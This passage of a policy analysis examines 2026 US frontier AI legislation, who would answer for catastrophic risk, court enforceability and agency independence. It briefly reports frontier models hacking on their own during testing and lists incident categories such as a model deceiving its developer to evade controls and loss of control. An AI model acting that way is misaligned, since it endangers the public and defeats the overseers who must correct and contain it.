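
In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a September markup of the bill. He also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

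Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The American AI Security Act arrived that month, with little time left before the elections. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

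Trump's opposition to regulation was a large part of the difficulty. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while he remained opposed. Two months before an election, Republican leaders had little reason to use scarce floor time on a bill that their president might veto.

Democrats then won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Republicans who want preemption have their best chance of getting it on favorable terms while they still hold the majority. Democrats can expect a stronger position if they wait, as Republicans could after the 2024 election.

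A *lame-duck session*, the weeks between an election and the new Congress, leaves little time to pass a standalone AI bill. AI legislation would have its best chance as part of the annual defense bill or the government funding that Congress has to deal with by December 11. A short provision authorizing the institute would be much easier to add to either than the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause alone could endanger a bill that leaders need to pass.

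If nothing passes, members will have to reintroduce their bills in January, under committee chairs from the other party. Investigations will probably come faster than legislation. House Democrats have signaled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules, after frontier models carried out hacks on their own during testing. Johnson (2026) reported on December 2, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that Republicans complain the government is not enforcing existing laws.

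A committee majority can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Such oversight could make the September accord more useful than it looks, because a committee could ask each company for the audit reports it promised its own board and publish the answers.

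Legislation still has to get past Trump. Overriding a veto would take up to 67 votes in the Senate alone, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance to steer Congress toward light rules that address core concerns. Some of the pressure for standards comes from closer to the industry. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety*).

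The most likely deal is probably still preemption of state laws in exchange for federal duties, because the administration wants preemption and only Congress can provide it. Democrats will be able to ask for more in return than Trahan could in June. But they may prefer to keep the state laws and wait for a different president, who could take office in January 2029.

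## What a statute would change about who is responsible

A frontier AI law could leave nobody answerable for catastrophic risk, even if Congress and the White House agree on it. Congress can word a duty so loosely that no official could ever breach it, or divide it among so many offices that each can say another is responsible.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole organization. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to ask what each person caused, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

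*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines officials' common excuse that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. If the excuse works for one official, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. People can also use it to excuse neglect. An official who ignored a warning about an AI model could say that three other agencies had the same warning and would have ignored it too.

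Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to watch for weaknesses in an organization and get them fixed. This involves more people, but each has a precisely defined job. He wants these overseers to be both independent and well informed, and he admits that the two goals conflict, because people learn most about an organization by being close to it. The AI institute has already run into this conflict. Collin Burns, who had worked at two leading AI companies, left the director's post within days, reportedly because one of them was Anthropic.

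Naming a responsible official is not enough, though, if that official lacks the authority to do the job. The 9/11 Commission proposed a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordination, but Thompson notes that the director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff.

He also warns against giving one agency conflicting jobs. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, several agencies oversaw drilling and none had overall authority. The main one, the Minerals Management Service, had to promote drilling as well as keep it safe. The government later split the agency into three.

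The Commerce Department has a milder version of that conflict. It promotes American industry, and since 2025 the institute has had to test American companies' models while also guarding those companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The conflict matters less while the institute has no power over companies, but under the FRONTIER Act the department would write safety rules and could stop a model's release.

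### Why shared duties leave gaps, and when overlap helps

Congress often creates the many-hands problem itself. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how agencies work together.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) discuss several possible reasons Congress divides programs among agencies. One is that congressional committees want a share of any new program for the agencies they oversee. Another is that members can take credit when a shared program helps their voters and blame somebody else's agency when it fails.

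Splitting a power between agencies is also sometimes the only way to get a law passed. Suppose the Senate trusts the Energy Department to be strict with AI developers, while the House trusts Commerce to be lenient. Each chamber might prefer no law to one that gives all the power to the other's preferred agency. Both could accept a law that splits it, because they expect the outcome to fall in between.

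This can leave a gap even if every agency does its job. Before the 2008 crisis, five federal agencies each regulated part of the American financial industry. Critics said the system duplicated work and missed the dangers of new financial conglomerates. Freeman and Rossi argue that severe fragmentation can make systemic risk worse when no agency is responsible for the whole. In 2010 Congress kept most of the regulators and added a council to watch for threats to the entire financial system.

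Federal work on AI is split in a similar way. The Energy Department understands nuclear weapons, the NSA understands hacking, and the institute tests models for several dangers by agreement. Each could find a model tolerable in its own field, while nobody considers whether a model somewhat dangerous in every field should be released.

Overlap can also provide a useful backup. If a drilling regulator is lax, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the fault. The same can be true of AI testers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful tester misses a dangerous capability one time in five. Two careful testers working independently would both miss it one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if each relies on the other and becomes careless enough to miss it half the time, both will miss it one time in four (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), which is worse than having one careful tester.

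Scholars disagree about which of these is more common. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that agencies with duplicate powers most often abdicate. Overlap is more likely to work as insurance if each agency must meet its duty with its own results, not another's. The testers also need separate evidence, because if both rely on the developer's own tests, they will probably miss the same things.

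Merging the agencies is seldom realistic, because committees and agencies defend the powers they have. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, observed that the question of how far to combine or split decisions will always arise. For AI, it may make sense to let several agencies test models but make one official responsible for collecting the results and deciding what to do about them. Biden's 2024 memorandum had the institute collect the results but did not require anyone to decide what to do about them.

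### What makes an official answerable

Officials can sometimes fairly say that they did not know about a problem or could not have done anything about it. Congress can make both excuses harder to use by drafting a law carefully.

A statute can make one person responsible for each decision. Under the June 2026 order, Congress knows to question the NSA director if the definition misses a dangerous model, but the three departments that designed the voluntary framework can blame one another if it works badly. A statute should also specify who takes over when a post is empty, which the one on the pandemic office does not.

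A single named official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for the loss of a useful model, has a reason to block too much. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by giving its stop orders an end date and letting companies challenge them.

Replacing "may" with "shall" is not enough if the duty is only to "evaluate frontier systems", because an office could meet that duty with very little work. A statute that said the office "shall complete an evaluation of each covered model within 30 days of receiving it" would let an outsider count the failures.

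An official who has no power to demand information has a good excuse for not knowing it. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an official who could have demanded the information and did not would fail that test. The power to demand information therefore adds to an official's responsibility even when it is not used.

Money affects the second excuse. The Federal Register text of the June order makes all its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency can say it lacked the funds. A mandatory test can also fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal that would require the testing institute to evaluate models before release. The institute could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release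 the model anyway. The value of the testing would therefore depend on the institute's capacity to finish in time. An office that gets $10 million a year might miss the deadline for many models, which could then be released without a completed evaluation.

Funding for several years would help, because good testers are expensive and an office with one year of money can't promise them a job. Congress would give up some control, though, since the yearly budget is one of its better chances to question an agency.

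The June order does not require reports to Congress, which would give people outside the executive branch a record of what officials knew. A useful reporting duty sets a date, specifies the contents and names who receives the report. Members can hold hearings on a report, and the official can't later deny knowing what it contained, though a report alone doesn't let Congress force the official to stop a model.

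### Which duties a court will enforce

Congress could also let courts hold officials to their duties. Two Supreme Court decisions set most of the limits.

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah. A statute required the Interior Department to manage certain areas to keep them suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups said the department was letting vehicles damage the land, and asked a court to make it act.

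The justices unanimously refused, holding that a court can compel an agency only to take a "discrete agency action that it is required to take". The wilderness statute set a mandatory goal but let the department choose how to reach it. If judges could enforce broad goals, they would end up supervising agencies' daily work.

The justices also gave an example of a duty that courts can enforce. In 1996 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain telephone rules. A court could have ordered the commission to issue the rules if they were late, but could not have told it what to put in them.

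A duty to "protect the public from catastrophic AI risk" would almost certainly fail this test, but a duty to issue rules within 180 days would pass. A duty to decide by a fixed date whether to restrict a particular model would also pass, although a judge could not order the official to restrict it.

It is harder to compel an agency to enforce the law against companies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs that it had never approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, partly because an agency has limited staff and knows better than a judge which violations deserve attention.

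Congress can overcome this presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement power. The Court's example was a labor law under which the secretary of labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. In 1975 the Court had allowed judicial review of a secretary's refusal to sue under that law.

The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a dangerous model but does not require it, so a court would probably not review a refusal. A version closer to the labor law would require the secretary to investigate whenever an outside assessor reports an imminent catastrophic risk, and to issue an order if the evidence meets a stated standard. If the duty did not start with an outside report, a secretary could avoid it by never looking for the risk.

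In 1985 the justices left open whether courts could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounts to abdication. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that they had also left open whether courts could review an agency's refusal to enforce a valid regulation that is still in effect. Commerce did roughly that with the AI Diffusion Rule, so a challenger might have had an argument for review.

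But a plaintiff also needs a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of a pandemic is a small risk shared by everyone. A duty to publish may be easier to enforce. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they lacked information that they argued a statute required to be public. A researcher who wanted an overdue safety report might have a similar claim, though a court could not order the release of properly classified material.

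### Protected leadership after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Lewis's data on agencies suggest that an AI office would last longer if Congress limited the president's control over it, but Congress has now lost much of its power to do so. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected commissioners from such firings.

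The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials whom the president can fire remain accountable to him, "and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

Roberts's argument partly addresses the many-hands problem, because a president who can fire every agency head has fewer excuses for what they do. But it is also a form of the hierarchical responsibility that Thompson criticized. Voters judge a president on hundreds of matters at once and can't punish him for ignoring a warning they never heard about.

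On the same day as the ruling, the Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, upholding their protection and citing the Fed's distinct history. The Court did not settle whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. The director of the AI institute might be one of them.

The majority also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The case for protecting a director from removal at will is therefore stronger at an institute that only tests models by agreement than at an agency that can halt a release. That is unfortunate, because a director who can halt a release would probably face more political pressure. Members of a new AI commission with regulatory powers would most likely serve at the president's pleasure, even if they came from both parties.

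According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an official, set procedures that an agency must follow before acting, or require a minimum number of members to be present for a commission to act. A minimum is a poor fit for emergencies because an AI commission could not stop a dangerous model if a president had left too many seats empty.

Congress could also place some of the independent oversight outside the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An office alongside the Government Accountability Office could test models with companies' consent and report to Congress, though it could not give companies orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors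 and assign them to developers. This would remove one conflict of interest, because companies could not choose their own auditors. But the president would probably still control the federal body.

### A dangerous finding under five sets of rules

Suppose a large developer finds, six weeks before a planned release, that its new model seriously helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody has stolen the model, and no one outside the company knows about the finding. The table compares what federal rules would require. It uses the House's AI Security and Innovation Act as the bill that only authorizes the institute and the FRONTIER Act as the bill that binds developers.

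| Rules | Who must be told | Who must act | Who answers for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Commerce, when it asks | Nobody | The commerce secretary, for failing to ask |
| After revocation, before June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | No federal official |
| June 2026 order | Nobody | Nobody | The NSA director, but only for deciding which models are covered |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody | Nobody; the director may warn the National Security Council | The institute's director, for failing to evaluate frontier systems |
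| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, if an outside assessor judges the risk imminent | The company, under its safety plan; the secretary may stop the model | The company, the assessor and, politically, the secretary |

Under the 2023 order, Commerce could demand the test results, but they might have arrived too late. If Commerce had put its proposed quarterly rule into effect and the company had made its discovery on January 16, its next notice would have been due on April 15. If the bureau had replied with questions that day, the company would have had until May 15 to answer. By then the model would have been on sale for more than two months. The survey that Commerce actually sent in January 2024 would not have covered a later discovery unless the department asked again.

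After Trump revoked the order, the company could have released the model without telling any federal employee, though it might have told the institute's testers if it had an agreement with them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, so a state office might have learned something. But the state has no duty to tell the federal government. Under the text published by CounselStack, a legal database, officials "may" pass on reports of safety incidents and reports from employees. The clause does not mention the risk summaries, so an employee's complaint might have reached the federal government more easily than the company's own assessment.

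The June 2026 order would help only by chance. If the model was also good at hacking and the company took part, government testers would have up to 30 days with it and might notice its knowledge of biology. But the order makes access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", and the administration has not published the terms, so the testers might not be free to tell a biologist in another department. Under the September accord, the finding would go to a committee of the company's own board.

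A bill that only authorizes the institute would help if the company chose to share the finding, because the director could take it directly to the National Security Council. But the director would have no power to ask for the finding if the company didn't share it.

Even the FRONTIER Act would not require a company to report a bad result in a planned test as an incident. The Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, lists four kinds: stolen model weights, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, loss of control, and a fourth kind that requires harm.

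Other parts of the bill would partly make up for this. The company's safety plan must cover how it assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether to deploy a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the plan ruled out releasing such a model, releasing it would break the law. But an auditor might not check until the following year. Only the largest developers would have an outside assessor monitoring them continuously, and the assessor might not consider the risk "imminent" while the model stayed inside the company.

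A narrower bill fits this case better. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It would make developers report dangerous capabilities as well as accidents and security breaches, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Companies would have seven days to notify the commerce secretary, according to a PolicyRisk summary, and the secretary would then have 48 hours to tell certain congressional leaders if the risk was imminent. In this scenario, the government would hear about the model five weeks before its release.

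In September, senators were also negotiating a broader draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the government found a model unsafe, releasing it without fixing the problem would be hard to defend as reasonable care.

Combining these ideas could close most of the gap. The developer would have to report the finding within a week. The commerce secretary would then have a fixed number of days to decide in writing whether to restrict the model, and would have to send the decision to named members of Congress. The secretary could still decide wrongly, but doing nothing would breach a specific duty. After a disaster, investigators would be able to tell whether the secretary had signed a decision or missed the deadline.

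### Objections to writing the duties into law

A common objection to a statute is that AI changes faster than Congress acts, so a threshold of 10^26 operations written into law could stay wrong for years. Moran's bill would avoid this by having the secretary define covered models by what they can do, in rules written within 180 days.

Leaving definitions to an agency risks delay. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Congress could cover the gap by writing a temporary threshold that applies until the agency finishes its rule, as Biden did in the 2023 order. It should let the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

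Congress might also choose the wrong agency. NIST is good at measurement but has little experience compelling companies to act, and the Energy Department may be better at handling secrets. Freeman and Rossi expect that once Congress assigns a job, the arrangement will be hard to change, because committees, agencies and the groups that benefit will defend it. A required review after a few years would give Congress an occasion to move the work. That is safer than ending the whole program on a set date, because the duties would continue if Congress could not agree on a change. Waiting until the best agency is certain also has a drawback, since no agency has the duty in the meantime.

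Others doubt any agency can now do the job well. The Federation of American Scientists argues that neutral technical oversight by independent agencies will be much weaker because of *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes.

*Loper Bright* would make a vaguely worded AI law risky, because a judge might read its key terms more narrowly than the agency's experts do. But the Court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, and that judges must respect that discretion within limits. The decision is therefore a stronger argument against stretching old statutes than against passing a new one. Commerce would have found it easier to defend the 2023 reporting duty or the Fable letter under a law that mentioned AI models.

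A hostile administration might also leave the law in place but stop enforcing it. Congress can't fully prevent this, but it can give some enforcement power to people the president does not control. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue developers. Congress could also make some duties apply to companies directly, without a request from an agency. A company that ignored such a duty because one administration wasn't enforcing it would risk a lawsuit from the next, until the time limit for bringing a case ran out.

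Withheld money is a harder problem. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president hold back funds for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Much of the money was due to expire on September 30, before the 45 days ended, so he could block the spending without Congress's approval. Aid groups sued, and the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued.

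A president could withhold an AI office's one-year funding by proposing to cancel it so late in the fiscal year that it expires during the 45 days Congress has to consider the proposal. If Congress made the funds available for several years, they would not expire in that time, and the administration would have to release them if Congress did not approve the cancellation. Fees from large developers would also help if the statute let the office spend them directly, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did. The office would then depend partly on the companies it oversees, so Congress would need to set the fees itself and make them compulsory.
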